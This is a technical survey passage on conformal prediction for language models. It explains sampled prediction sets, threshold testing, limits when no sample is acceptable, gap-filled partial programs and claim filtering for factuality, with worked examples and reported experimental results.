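Even when a user can't get a trustworthy probability that one output is correct, they may be able to get a guarantee about a set of outputs. *Conformal prediction* is a family of statistical methods that return a set of candidates instead of a single answer. The user chooses an error rate in advance, and the method makes the sets large enough that, on average, no more than that share of them lacks a correct answer. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, but the sets are then usually larger.

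### How conformal prediction works

*Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) explains the method with a classifier that assigns a probability to each possible disease based on a clinical report. The method also requires a *calibration set*, a collection of reports with known diagnoses that were not used to train the classifier. A *score* measures how badly a diagnosis fits a report. A common choice is 1 minus the classifier's probability for that diagnosis. The *threshold* is the highest score a diagnosis can have and still be included in the set of candidate diagnoses.

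Suppose the hospital has 99 calibration reports and wants its sets to contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time. It computes the score of the right diagnosis for each report, sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the set for a new patient contains every disease to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 15%.

The right diagnosis for the new patient also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the new report resembles the old ones, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right diagnosis.

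The method's only assumption about the data is *exchangeability*, the formal version of "resembles". It means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change the probability of any pattern in the data. Random draws from a single source are exchangeable. The assumption fails if the hospital starts to see different kinds of patients, or if each request depends on the one before it, as in a conversation.

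The hospital can compare every disease on its list with the threshold, but nobody can do this with every possible text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴⁰ texts of 200 tokens. A calibration set with one right answer per case also doesn't suit a task with many acceptable outputs.

### Growing a set by sampling

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, avoided the list by calibrating the process of sampling from the model. They aim for a set that contains at least one acceptable output, as judged by an acceptance function, and build it as follows:

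1. Sample a candidate from the language model.
2. Discard the candidate if its quality score is too low, or if it is too similar to one already in the set.
3. Otherwise, add it to the set and compute a score for the whole set.
4. Stop if the set score has reached a threshold, or if the number of samples has reached a fixed limit. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The procedure calibrates three thresholds, one each for quality, similarity and the set score. Quach and colleagues measured quality by the model's probability for the text, adjusted for length. They measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They tried several set scores, including the number of samples so far, the highest quality score in the set and the sum of the quality scores.

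The table below shows the procedure applied to two chest X-rays, for which a model drafted radiology reports. A set's score is the sum of its reports' scores, and sampling stops when this sum reaches 28.2. All scores are in hundred-thousandths.

| Draft report | First X-ray: quality | First X-ray: sum | Second X-ray: quality | Second X-ray: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
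| 2 | 1.98 | 3.43 | 0.007 | 1.97 |
| 3 | 536 | 539 | 0.024 | 1.99 |
| 4 | | | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| 5 | | | 46.9 | 72.4 |

For the first X-ray, sampling stopped after three drafts, and the third counted as acceptable. For the second, it stopped after five drafts, none of which counted as acceptable. That miss is consistent with the guarantee, because Quach and colleagues had set the tolerated miss rate for this demonstration at 70%.

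### Testing thresholds as hypotheses

Their guarantee has two levels:

P( P(the set contains an acceptable output) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over new prompts, with the thresholds fixed. The tolerated miss rate is ε, so an ε of 20% requires at least 80% of candidate sets to contain an acceptable output. The outer probability is over the calibration sets a user might have collected. An unlucky calibration set can make a bad choice of thresholds look good, and δ limits the chance of this.

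Quach and colleagues chose the thresholds with a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learn then Test*. It starts from the hypothesis that a given setting of the thresholds is bad, meaning that its true miss rate is above ε. The user runs the setting on n calibration prompts and counts the misses, m. The p-value is

p = P( Binomial(n, ε) ≤ m ),

the chance of seeing m or fewer misses if the true miss rate were exactly ε. If the true rate were higher, so few misses would be even less likely. When p is no more than δ, the user rejects the hypothesis and treats the setting as valid.

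With 100 calibration prompts, a tolerated miss rate of 20% and a δ of 0.05, the user can accept a setting with at most 13 misses. A setting with a true miss rate of 20% would produce 13 or fewer misses in 4.7% of calibration sets, which is below δ, and 14 or fewer in 8.0%, which is above it. With 1,000 prompts the limit is 178 misses, or 17.8%, so more data allows the observed miss rate to be closer to the tolerated one.

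Ordinary conformal prediction would allow 19 misses in 100, because it controls the miss rate only on average over calibration sets. If no two scores tie, the resulting threshold has a true miss rate above 20% for about 46% of calibration sets. The stricter limit of 13 misses reduces that share to at most 5%.

A user who tests many settings gives bad ones more chances to pass by luck. The *Bonferroni correction* compensates by dividing δ by the number of settings. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that *fixed sequence testing* was often much more powerful. In this method, the user orders the settings before looking at the calibration results, starting with the one most likely to be valid. The user then tests each setting at the full δ and stops at the first failure. A bad setting can pass only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which has at most a 5% chance.

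This invented example applies both methods to six settings that differ only in the number of samples per prompt:

| Samples per prompt | Misses in 100 | p-value | Bonferroni (limit 0.0083) | Fixed sequence (limit 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 0.0009 | valid | valid |
| 15 | 9 | 0.002 | valid | valid |
| 10 | 11 | 0.013 | not valid | valid |
| 7 | 13 | 0.047 | not valid | valid |
| 5 | 17 | 0.27 | not valid | not valid, testing stops |
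| 3 | 24 | 0.87 | not valid | not tested |

With fixed sequence testing, the user can take 7 samples per prompt instead of 15. Settings with three thresholds have no obvious order, so Quach and colleagues used one part of their data to find and rank promising combinations and a separate part to test them. They then picked a valid setting that gave small sets and wasted few samples. The guarantee still holds after this choice because it covers all the valid settings at once. If no setting passes, the user gets no guarantee at that miss rate.

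### X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia

Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with at most 20 samples per prompt:

| Task | Model | What counted as acceptable | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | A small model trained on 176,078 X-rays | A labelling program gives the draft and the radiologist's report the same labels for 14 conditions | 15,658 |
| News summaries | T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters | ROUGE-L of at least 0.35 against a human summary | 7,490 |
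| Trivia questions | LLaMA-13B | Exact match with a listed answer, ignoring case, articles and punctuation | 14,669 |

Each of 100 trials used a random 10% of the prompts to rank settings, 20% to test them and 70% to measure the results. The experiments kept δ at 0.05 and varied ε, the tolerated miss rate. The average miss rate was often close to ε and never above it. This average only partly tests the guarantee, because δ limits how often the miss rate in an individual trial exceeds ε.

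The choice of set score affected the size of the sets and the number of unnecessary samples, but not the guarantee. On trivia questions, averaged over the achievable miss rates, scoring a set by its best member or by the sum gave sets less than half as large as counting samples did. For the longer texts, counting samples gave sets of competitive size. Scoring by the best member generally led to the fewest unnecessary samples after the first acceptable one.

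Calibration can still take a lot of work, because someone has to judge many candidates for every calibration prompt. *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (2024) reduces the number of judgements by applying filters one after another and calibrating each separately. This saves the most work when human experts do the judging.

### What the acceptance check lets through

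The guarantee covers only what the acceptance check measures. In the first X-ray example, the radiologist had found probable scarring at the top of both lungs and the base of the left one. The draft mentioned it only at the top of the right lung, but passed because the labelling program doesn't distinguish left from right. For the second X-ray, the fourth draft reported an enlarged heart and worsening fluid in the lungs, as the radiologist had, but failed because it also mentioned possible fluid around the lungs.

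The news summaries have the same problem. One article was about part of a boat, probably from the 2011 Japanese tsunami, that had turned up off Oregon. The human summary said that the debris would go to a landfill and contained fish normally found in Japanese waters. The model's thirteenth summary mentioned both the landfill and the fish but failed because its ROUGE-L was too low. The nineteenth passed, although it mentioned neither and was almost identical in content to the first summary, which had failed.

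*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) objects that any conformal method that redefines correctness may accept incomplete or misleading answers, which weakens the connection between its guarantee and whether the answer is right.

Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds when the check is stricter than the true requirement. If 80% of the sets contain an output that passes the strict check, at least 80% contain an acceptable one. However, a stricter check leads to larger sets or leaves no valid setting. With a lenient check, the guarantee can fail, and each candidate added to a set is another chance for a bad output to pass. If a checker passes 2% of bad outputs and its errors are independent, it has a 33% chance of passing at least one of 20 bad candidates. A rate of false passes that seems negligible for single outputs could therefore make many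 sets count as successes when they contain no acceptable output.

### When no sample is acceptable

Thresholds can only choose among the candidates the model has produced. If 20 samples contain no acceptable output for 15% of prompts, even a set of all 20 candidates will miss 15% of the time, so no threshold can guarantee a miss rate of 10% or less. Quach and colleagues recognised this limit, and their method returns no valid setting in such cases. Several later conformal methods assumed that sampling always produces an acceptable answer, or left out the calibration cases without one.

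Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, estimate the limit before choosing an error rate. They count the calibration questions for which none of the samples is acceptable. They then look for the strictest threshold on candidates' confidence scores that satisfies

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ tolerated miss rate.

If 300 of 2,000 calibration questions have no acceptable sample, keeping every candidate leaves 300 misses, and the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 301/2,001, or about 15%. For 100 questions and a 20% miss rate, the same rule gives the limit of 19 misses mentioned above. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and has no separate δ.

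They tested this on six collections of questions, including medical and financial ones, with five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and 20 samples per question. The sets typically missed too often when the tolerated miss rate was below the estimated minimum, but missed at close to the tolerated rate or less when it was above. Changing how they scored the candidates changed the size of the sets but had little effect on this pattern. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026), which also builds its sets from sampled answers, likewise treats guarantees as meaningful only above this minimum.

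Taking more samples lowers the minimum, but with diminishing returns. *MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Llama-3.1-8B produced no acceptable answer to trivia questions from TriviaQA. An answer was acceptable if its similarity to the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached a chosen level.

| Similarity required | 5 samples | 10 samples | 15 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
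| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.7 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 8.6% | 7.6% |

The definition of an acceptable answer affects the failure rate here far more than the number of samples does. At the strictest level, quadrupling the samples cuts the failure rate by less than half. With 20 samples, raising the required similarity from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies the failure rate by 17. A low minimum miss rate may therefore result from a lenient check rather than a capable model.

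Hu and colleagues separate these sampling failures from selection failures, in which the model produces an acceptable answer but the threshold removes it. If sampling fails 7.6% of the time and the threshold removes every acceptable answer in 10% of the remaining cases, the total miss rate is

7.6% + 92.4% × 10% = 16.8%.

A user who wants a total failure rate of 10% has to reduce selection failures to about 2.6%, which means keeping nearly all the candidates. Separating the two kinds of failure also shows whether to spend money on more samples or on a better score. The guarantee for selection needs an extra assumption. Hu and colleagues calibrate the threshold on the model's uncertainty about the reference answers, including ones it never produced, so they must assume that these uncertainties behave like those of acceptable answers to new questions.

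### Predicting which questions have a match

In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) calls a question *matchable* if at least one sampled answer matches the reference. Three models of roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters generated 50 answers each to questions from six collections. The target was for 90% of the sets of candidate answers to contain a match.

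Coverage, the share of sets that contained an acceptable output, reached 90% for only 2 of the 18 combinations of model and collection. In 16 of the 18, it equaled the share of matchable questions, so larger sets could not have helped. For Qwen3-8B, that share was 81% on TriviaQA, 53% on PopQA and 37% on SimpleQA, all collections of factual questions. Over all the questions, the matchable share was only slightly higher for Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters, than for Qwen3-8B (66.0% versus 61.1%).

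Azizi therefore trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether it would be matchable, and calibrated a separate threshold for the questions that it predicted would be. Let α be the tolerated miss rate and ρ the share of these questions that turn out to have no match. Coverage within the group then satisfies

1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − ρ.

With α at 10% and ρ at 15%, coverage is between 75% and 85%. It can't exceed 85% because no set can contain a match that the model didn't produce. If ρ is greater than α, coverage can't reach the target even within the selected group.

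Over 78 evaluations, coverage averaged 0.74 in the predicted-matchable group, compared with 0.65 for all questions. The classifier raised the average by excluding many unmatchable questions, which doesn't improve the answers to any question. It was only moderately good at identifying them, with an average AUROC of 0.67, and coverage in the group was still well below 0.90.

Azizi also trained a detector that could use the 50 sampled answers to decide whether to abstain. The success rate was 92%, counting an abstention as a success when no answer matched the reference. But the detector abstained on 46% of the questions, and for about 43% of those, one of the answers did match.

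*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) uses a different signal, the *missing mass*, which is the probability that the next sample will be an answer the model hasn't given yet. Good and Turing's classical estimate of it is the share of samples whose answer has appeared exactly once. If 10 of 50 samples are answers that appeared only once, the estimate is 20%. The method keeps sampling while each new sample substantially reduces the missing mass.

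Estimating the missing mass helps decide when to stop sampling, but a low estimate doesn't mean the model has found the right answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times has an estimated missing mass of zero. In Azizi's comparison, a Good–Turing signal had an AUROC of 0.55 for detecting questions with no match, while the trained detector had 0.78. Comparing programs had a similar problem when Claude 4 Opus repeated its mistakes in all ten programs.

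Azizi, Li and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues compared sampled answers with a reference. This works for most trivia questions, but less well for open-ended requests. Even a short question can have several right answers. For example, South Africa has three capitals, one for each branch of government, so if the reference were Pretoria, a set containing only Cape Town would count as a miss. The limits in these studies therefore apply to finding a match with the reference, and the limit on finding an acceptable output could be higher.

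### Predicting how many samples to take

In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025) count a program as acceptable if it passes all the tests for its task, which is a more direct check than whether it resembles a reference solution. For mathematics and trivia questions, they require an exact match with the reference answer.

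The method predicts the required number of samples from the prompt, before the model writes anything. A small predictor first estimates p, the chance that a single sample is acceptable. If samples succeed independently, the number needed to keep the chance of total failure at or below α is

ln α / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

For a p of 30% and an α of 20%, this gives five samples. The estimate of p may be wrong, so the method corrects the result using calibration tasks. It records how many more samples each task needed than the formula predicted, then adds a high enough value from these shortfalls to every new prediction. If the correction is three, the user takes eight samples for this prompt and discards only duplicates.

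A prompt with a p of 5% would need 32 samples by the formula, and 35 after the correction. Shahrokhi and colleagues allowed at most 25, so the method would abstain on that prompt but could still answer easier ones. In contrast, *Conformal Language Modeling* either finds a valid setting for all prompts or returns nothing for any of them.

On MATH, a collection of competition problems, GPT-4o-mini produced a correct answer within 25 samples about 85% of the time, so a method that always answers can't guarantee a miss rate below about 15%. The earlier method found no valid setting until the tolerated miss rate reached 20%, and found one consistently only at 25%, partly because its filters sometimes discard correct answers.

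The new method could work at lower tolerated miss rates by abstaining on hard problems. At a rate of about 10%, it returned a set with a correct answer for at least 45% of the prompts on MATH and two other collections. Its best version estimated p from the internal activations of a language model reading the prompt. GPT-4o-mini's activations aren't public, so Shahrokhi and colleagues used those of a much smaller model, Phi-2. This version did worse on the programming tasks in MBPP, probably because the predictor was trained on only 150 of them.

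These guarantees count every abstention as a success because a method that abstains formally returns the set of all possible outputs, which is sure to contain an acceptable one. A method that abstains on 40% of prompts and returns a set with no acceptable output on another 10% meets a 90% guarantee, but it fails on one in six of the prompts it answers. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* argues that the error rate among answered prompts is more useful to control, since a user can see whether the system has answered.

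### An average over prompts, not a probability for one

None of these guarantees gives the probability that the set for one particular prompt contains an acceptable output. Suppose 80% of prompts are easy and 20% are hard. If the sets contain an acceptable output for 95% of the easy prompts and 70% of the hard ones, the overall rate is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

A 90% guarantee that the set contains an acceptable output is an average over prompts, so a user with a hard prompt might have only a 70% chance of getting such a set. Campos and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee a chosen rate for every individual case without stronger assumptions about the data.

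*Mondrian* conformal prediction, which Azizi used for the predicted-matchable questions, gives a guarantee for each group of cases by setting a separate threshold for each. The groups might be easy and hard prompts, or different medical specialties. The user has to define them in advance and collect enough calibration cases for each. Campos and colleagues cite about 1,000 cases as a reasonable calibration set for ordinary conformal prediction, so ten groups could require 10,000. Within each group, the guarantee still holds only on average.

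Li and colleagues observed that harder or more ambiguous questions typically need larger sets, and they suggest using average set size as a measure of uncertainty. But a small set can mean that the model was confidently wrong. For one news article, Quach and colleagues' method stopped after two summaries because both had high quality scores, but both left out main points of the human summary and neither was acceptable.

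The guarantee also doesn't help a user choose among the members of the set. Suppose a set of eight programs has an 80% chance of containing at least one that works. A program picked at random from the set has a 10% chance of working if there is never more than one working program, and an 80% chance if all eight work whenever any does. Li and colleagues point out that a user can always take the candidate with the highest confidence score, but the guarantee doesn't cover that choice.

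A user who has tests for the new task can run them and keep a program that passes, so the guarantee is most useful when tests or expert judgements exist only for past tasks. Someone then has to read the candidates to choose one, and reading eight programs takes far more work than reading eight answers to a trivia question.

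## Programs with gaps and reports with claims removed

Another group of conformal methods returns a single output instead of a set, and deletes its doubtful parts until the rest meets a guarantee. Deleting parts of a program leaves code with a gap, and the guarantee is that some way of filling the gap is correct. When the output is a report, the methods guarantee that everything left in the shortened version is true. As before, both guarantees hold on average over many tasks.

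### Cutting a subtree out of a program

A computer reads a program as a *syntax tree*. In `print([1, 2, 3])`, the function call is at the top, the list is a node below it, and the three numbers are nodes below the list. A *subtree* is a node together with everything under it. *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code* (Khakhar, Mell and Bastani, 2023) proposed replacing doubtful subtrees with gaps, written as "??". Replacing whole subtrees can give `print([??])` or `print(??)`, but never `print([??)`, which has an unmatched bracket.

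Code with gaps is a *partial program*, and it stands for every program that someone could make by filling them. One of their examples is a database query that should count the car models made in the United States. The language model forgot to include the table of models, so its query would have counted manufacturers. The partial program was

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM countries AS t1 JOIN ?? ON ?? WHERE t1.countryname = "usa"`

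and one way of filling its two gaps gives the correct query.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation*, introduced a newer version called RisCoSet. It gives each node v a *surprise* π_v, the negative logarithm of the model's probability for that node given the nodes above it. A variable β_v is 1 if the method removes the node and 0 if it keeps it. For a threshold λ, the method solves

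minimise Σ β_v, subject to Σ π_v (1 − β_v) ≤ λ.

It removes as few nodes as possible while keeping the total surprise of the remaining code at or below λ. Removing a node also removes everything under it. The number of separate gaps is limited, and the limit was one in the main experiments.

In the invented line `return max(a, b + 1)`, the surprise is 0.01 for `return`, 0.05 for `max`, 0.02 for `a`, 0.1 for `b`, 0.3 for `+` and 0.9 for `1`, which adds up to 1.38.

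| Threshold λ | Partial program | Nodes removed (of 6) | Surprise left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | `return max(a, b + 1)` | 0 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | `return max(a, b + ??)` | 1 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | `return max(a, ??)` | 3 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | `return ??` | 5 | 0.01 |

To choose λ, the user needs past tasks with known correct programs. A partial program counts as a miss if none of the correct programs for its task contains all the code it kept. The risk at a given λ is the share of misses among n calibration tasks:

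R(λ) = (1/n) Σ 1{ no known correct program for task i fits the partial program }.

RisCoSet then applies the *Learn then Test* procedure, raising λ from zero and keeping the largest value that passes. If the tolerated miss rate is 10%, at least 90% of new partial programs have a correct filling, unless the calibration set was unrepresentative by chance.

### One correct program or several

The 2023 method calibrated against a single reference program per task. If the model sorted a list with a loop and the reference used Python's built-in sort, the method counted the loop as an error, and calibration made it delete more code. For each calibration task, Xu and colleagues sample 20 more programs from the model and add those that pass the task's tests to the list of correct ones. New tasks need no extra samples. Using one extra sample per calibration task led to larger gaps, while using more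 than five helped little.

The older method also requires the gaps to be nested, so anything it removes at a lenient threshold must stay removed at every stricter one. Suppose the best single gap is a constant on line 2 at a lenient threshold and a longer expression on line 7 at a strict one. Nesting rules out this pair, so the method has to either widen the gap at the strict threshold to cover both lines, which may mean removing most of the function, or accept a worse gap at the lenient threshold. RisCoSet can put the gap in a different place at each threshold.

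Xu and colleagues compared the methods on HumanEval, MBPP and 1,000 introductory problems from APPS, another collection of Python tasks. The programs came from DeepSeek-Coder-33B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. At a tolerated miss rate of 15%, RisCoSet removed 24.5% less code on MBPP and 20.3% less on APPS than the better of two earlier methods. Average coverage stayed above the target throughout.

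The gaps are still very large. In the 2023 experiments, with the same tolerated miss rate, the older method removed about 45% of the nodes in database queries and about 55% in Python. The query model's first attempt already matched the reference about 70% of the time, so raising coverage to 85% meant removing nearly half the code. The next table shows the same trade-off for RisCoSet on MBPP. The top row is the standard method. The other rows are from a variant that runs fewer tests during calibration because it accepts the programs with the highest model confidence as correct without running them. This weakens the guarantee.

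| Coverage guaranteed | Coverage observed | Code removed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.1% | 82.3% |
| 85.5% | 88.5% | 71.8% |
| 81% | 82.9% | 50.6% |
| 72% | 74.1% | 27.8% |
| 63% | 66.5% | 3.4% |

When RisCoSet kept nearly all the code, about two thirds of the programs could be completed correctly. Raising that share to 92% required deleting more than four fifths of the average program. This is partly because λ limits the total surprise, which grows with length, so long programs tend to lose code even when they are correct. RisCoSet also looks for faults using token probabilities, which barely separated working from failing programs in the studies of small code models.

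A partial program with everything removed can always be completed correctly, and Xu and colleagues note that its risk is zero. The 90% is therefore the probability that a programmer can keep the remaining code and still finish the task. It doesn't measure how much work is left. When a gap covers most of a function, the programmer still has nearly all the work to do. Khakhar and colleagues wrote in 2023 that user studies were still needed to compare ways of showing such sets to people.

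### Removing claims from prose

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied the same idea to prose. A vaguer statement is compatible with more possible facts, just as a program with a larger gap has more fillings. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true if he was born anywhere in the state, so it is safer than naming a farm. Their method makes an answer vaguer by deleting claims:

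1. GPT-4 splits the answer into separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a score. The best-performing score was the number of times the claim also appeared in five other answers to the same question.
3. The method drops every claim whose score is below a threshold.
4. GPT-4 joins the remaining claims into a new text.

The method sets its threshold using past answers in which people have checked every claim. Suppose an answer has four claims, each scored by the number of other samples it appeared in. The scores are 5, 4, 2 and 1, and only the claim that scored 2 is false. Any threshold above 2 leaves only true claims, although it also removes the true claim that scored 1. The method finds the lowest safe threshold for each checked answer and sets the overall threshold from these in the usual conformal way.

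Mohri and Hashimoto checked GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three collections. Removing around half of the claims from short biographies raised the share of answers with no false claim from between 25% and 30% to about 80%. For questions people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. For competition mathematics, removing about a tenth produced a similar gain. Each calibration set had only 25 answers, and the share achieved varied from set to set around the target, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

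Some of the shortened answers are still useful. The filter removed the date of birth from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy but kept his newspaper, books and teaching. Other answers no longer do what the user asked. GPT-4's answer about "John Estes" listed four people of that name, and the filter kept only the blues guitarist. In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to compute i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It got the first and third terms right but the second wrong, so its total was 3i instead of i. Removing the false claims leaves two correct terms and no answer, because the filter can't add the correct claims that GPT-4 left out.

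### Steps that depend on other steps

Checking claims one at a time works for a biography, where the date of birth doesn't depend on the job. In an argument, a later step may make no sense without an earlier one. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give an example about points on a straight line. The points are (2, −5), (p, −14), (p + 2, −17) and (13, q), and the task is to find p + q. The model's answer begins with these five steps:

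| Step | Depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. The slope between the second and third points is −3/2. | The question |
| 2. The slope between the first and second points is −9/(p − 2). | The question |
| 3. Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p − 2). | Steps 1 and 2 |
| 4. Solving this gives p = 8. | Step 3 |
| 5. The slope between the first and last points is (q + 5)/11. | The question |

All five steps are true. If a filter deletes step 2, "these" in step 3 refers to a missing slope, and a reader can't tell where −9/(p − 2) came from. Step 4 then depends on an unsupported equation. Only steps 1 and 5 still stand on their own. The earlier method deleted step 2 and kept step 3 in this example, and by its standard the result would be a success because each remaining claim is true.

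Rubin-Toles and colleagues require *coherent factuality*: each remaining step must follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps kept before it. GPT-4o draws a graph of which steps rely on which. For each possible threshold, the method removes the steps that are too risky, then any steps that depend on them. It calibrates the threshold on these pruned arguments. Using the earlier filtering method and pruning afterwards also gives coherent arguments, but often removes more than the user's target requires.

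On competition mathematics, 90% of the arguments shortened by the method were coherent and free of errors, and the method kept close to 80% of the steps. A language model generates the graphs, so they can be wrong. GPT-4o had trouble with long arguments. It also produced nonsensical graphs for biographies, some of them circular, because the facts in a biography have no natural order of dependence.

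Coherent factuality doesn't require the remaining steps to answer the question. A consistent argument about something else would pass, although the models in the study always tried to answer. At the 90% setting, 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the earlier filter. If 90% of outputs are error-free, about 58% of all outputs are both error-free and contain a correct final answer.

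### Marking doubtful parts without deleting them

Deleting a line makes it useless to a programmer, even if it was nearly right. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, instead estimate the probability that each line will need to change. In one of their examples, GPT-4o wrote `>=` in a function that needed `>`, and the rest of the code was correct. Marking that line would show a programmer where the fault is without removing any code. They cite an earlier experiment in which programmers benefited from such markings.

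To label the wrong lines, the researchers had GPT-4o write functions for four collections of tasks and ran the tests. When a function failed, two stronger models looked for the smallest repair that passed, and the lines changed by that repair count as wrong. These labels are approximate because a fault may have several small repairs in different places, and because some labels came from a comparison with a reference solution when neither model found a repair.

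The table gives skill scores for single lines after recalibration. A score of zero is no better than always forecasting the base rate. RepoCod contains functions from popular GitHub projects, while the other three collections contain self-contained exercises. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations. The last column is for a probe trained only on the other three collections.

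| Source of confidence | All four collections | RepoCod |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Agreement with five other samples | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o's own rating of each line | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Probe on a model with 0.5 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Probe on a model with 7 billion parameters | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The probes did best when they had been trained on similar tasks. On the realistic code, comparing several samples worked much better than any other method. The pooled figures may also overstate how well some methods work. GPT-4o solved 85% of the tasks in HumanEval+ and 24% of those in RepoCod, so a method can score better by recognising which collection a line came from.

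Programmers also need to know about missing code. In these labels, missing code is marked only on the token after the place where the repair inserted something. A program can therefore have mostly trustworthy lines and still leave out a requirement.

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for prose that likewise keeps the whole answer and attaches a probability to each claim. A reader can then look up the doubtful claims and accept the rest. The method splits an answer into claims of at most 15 words and scores each one by the model's confidence in it, by how often it recurs in other samples, or by a mixture of the two.

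On trivia questions with GPT-4o, this method was better calibrated than a simpler score based on the answer's token probabilities (expected calibration error of 0.006 against 0.090). But it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.62 against 0.77) and had a worse Brier score (0.208 against 0.163), so it was less useful for deciding which answers to check.

The method's calibration error rose to 0.412 on TruthfulQA, whose questions are built around common misconceptions and false premises. Its AUROC was 0.37, so false claims usually received higher confidence than true ones. Abbasli and colleagues attribute the failure to GPT-4o's confidence in fluent claims that are systematically wrong. For such questions, they recommend using an outside source of evidence or having another model cross-examine the answer. Cross-examination reduced the calibration error to 0.112 but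 left the AUROC at 0.41.

### How useful the shortened outputs are

A report with no claims contains no false ones, so conformal filters count an empty report as a success. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured how much this matters. They had GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B answer questions from three collections, with up to three searches of Wikipedia per question. A filter then removed claims that were not similar enough to the retrieved passages. If N is the event that at least one claim remains, and S the event that every remaining claim has support, then

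P(S) = 1 − P(N) + P(N) · P(S | N).

The first two terms give the share of empty answers, and the last gives the share of answers that are non-empty and fully supported. The table applies the formula to their results at a target of 95%. HotpotQA questions require several pieces of evidence, and Natural Questions has real Google searches.

| Model and questions | Not empty | Supported, if not empty | Not empty and supported | Counted as successes |
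|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36% | 95% | 35% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17% | 89% | 15% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51% | 96% | 49% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 39% | 93% | 36% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 21% | 91% | 19% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 60% | 95% | 57% | 97% |

Filtering GPT-6 Luna's answers on Natural Questions cut the share with an unsupported claim from 35% to about 2%, but it also cut the share that were fully supported from 65% to 15% and left 83% empty. Someone who can't tolerate any false claims might accept that, but someone who has time to check the answers would be better off with the originals.

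These results may be worse than necessary. Each calibration set had only 30 questions, so the 95% target forced the filter to use the strictest threshold that any of the 30 required. Similarity to a passage is also a crude measure of support, since a false claim can closely resemble the passage that contradicts it. A better score would remove fewer true claims with the same guarantee.

The guarantee also doesn't carry over to the answers that a user sees. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also studied answers based on several rounds of searching. In two of its settings, only 78% and 72% of the non-empty answers were fully supported. The overall rate was higher because it included the empty answers. Conformal methods that abstain on hard prompts have the same weakness.

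Long reports are especially likely to fail because a single false claim is enough to fail the whole report. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which claims are true or false independently, so the chance that a report has no errors is the product of each claim's chance of being true. If a report has 20 claims that are each 98% likely to be true, there is a 67% chance that all of them are. To raise this to 90%, a filter can keep only five claims. On average, only 0.3 of the 15 deleted claims would be false. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried tolerating a fixed share of false claims in each answer, but gained little from it.

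The number of remaining claims doesn't fully measure an output's usefulness, because the claim that answers the question may have been removed. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore measure *sufficient correctness*, which is whether an output still contains enough correct information to work out the answer. They also report this measure for just the outputs that were sufficient before filtering, to separate damage from the filter from the model's own failures. They found that filtered outputs were often of little use at high target levels, largely because many were empty. The guarantee also failed when the new questions differed from the calibration questions or the input contained distracting material.

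In the same study, small models trained to judge whether one text supports another gave scores as good as or better than those of language models asked for their confidence, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

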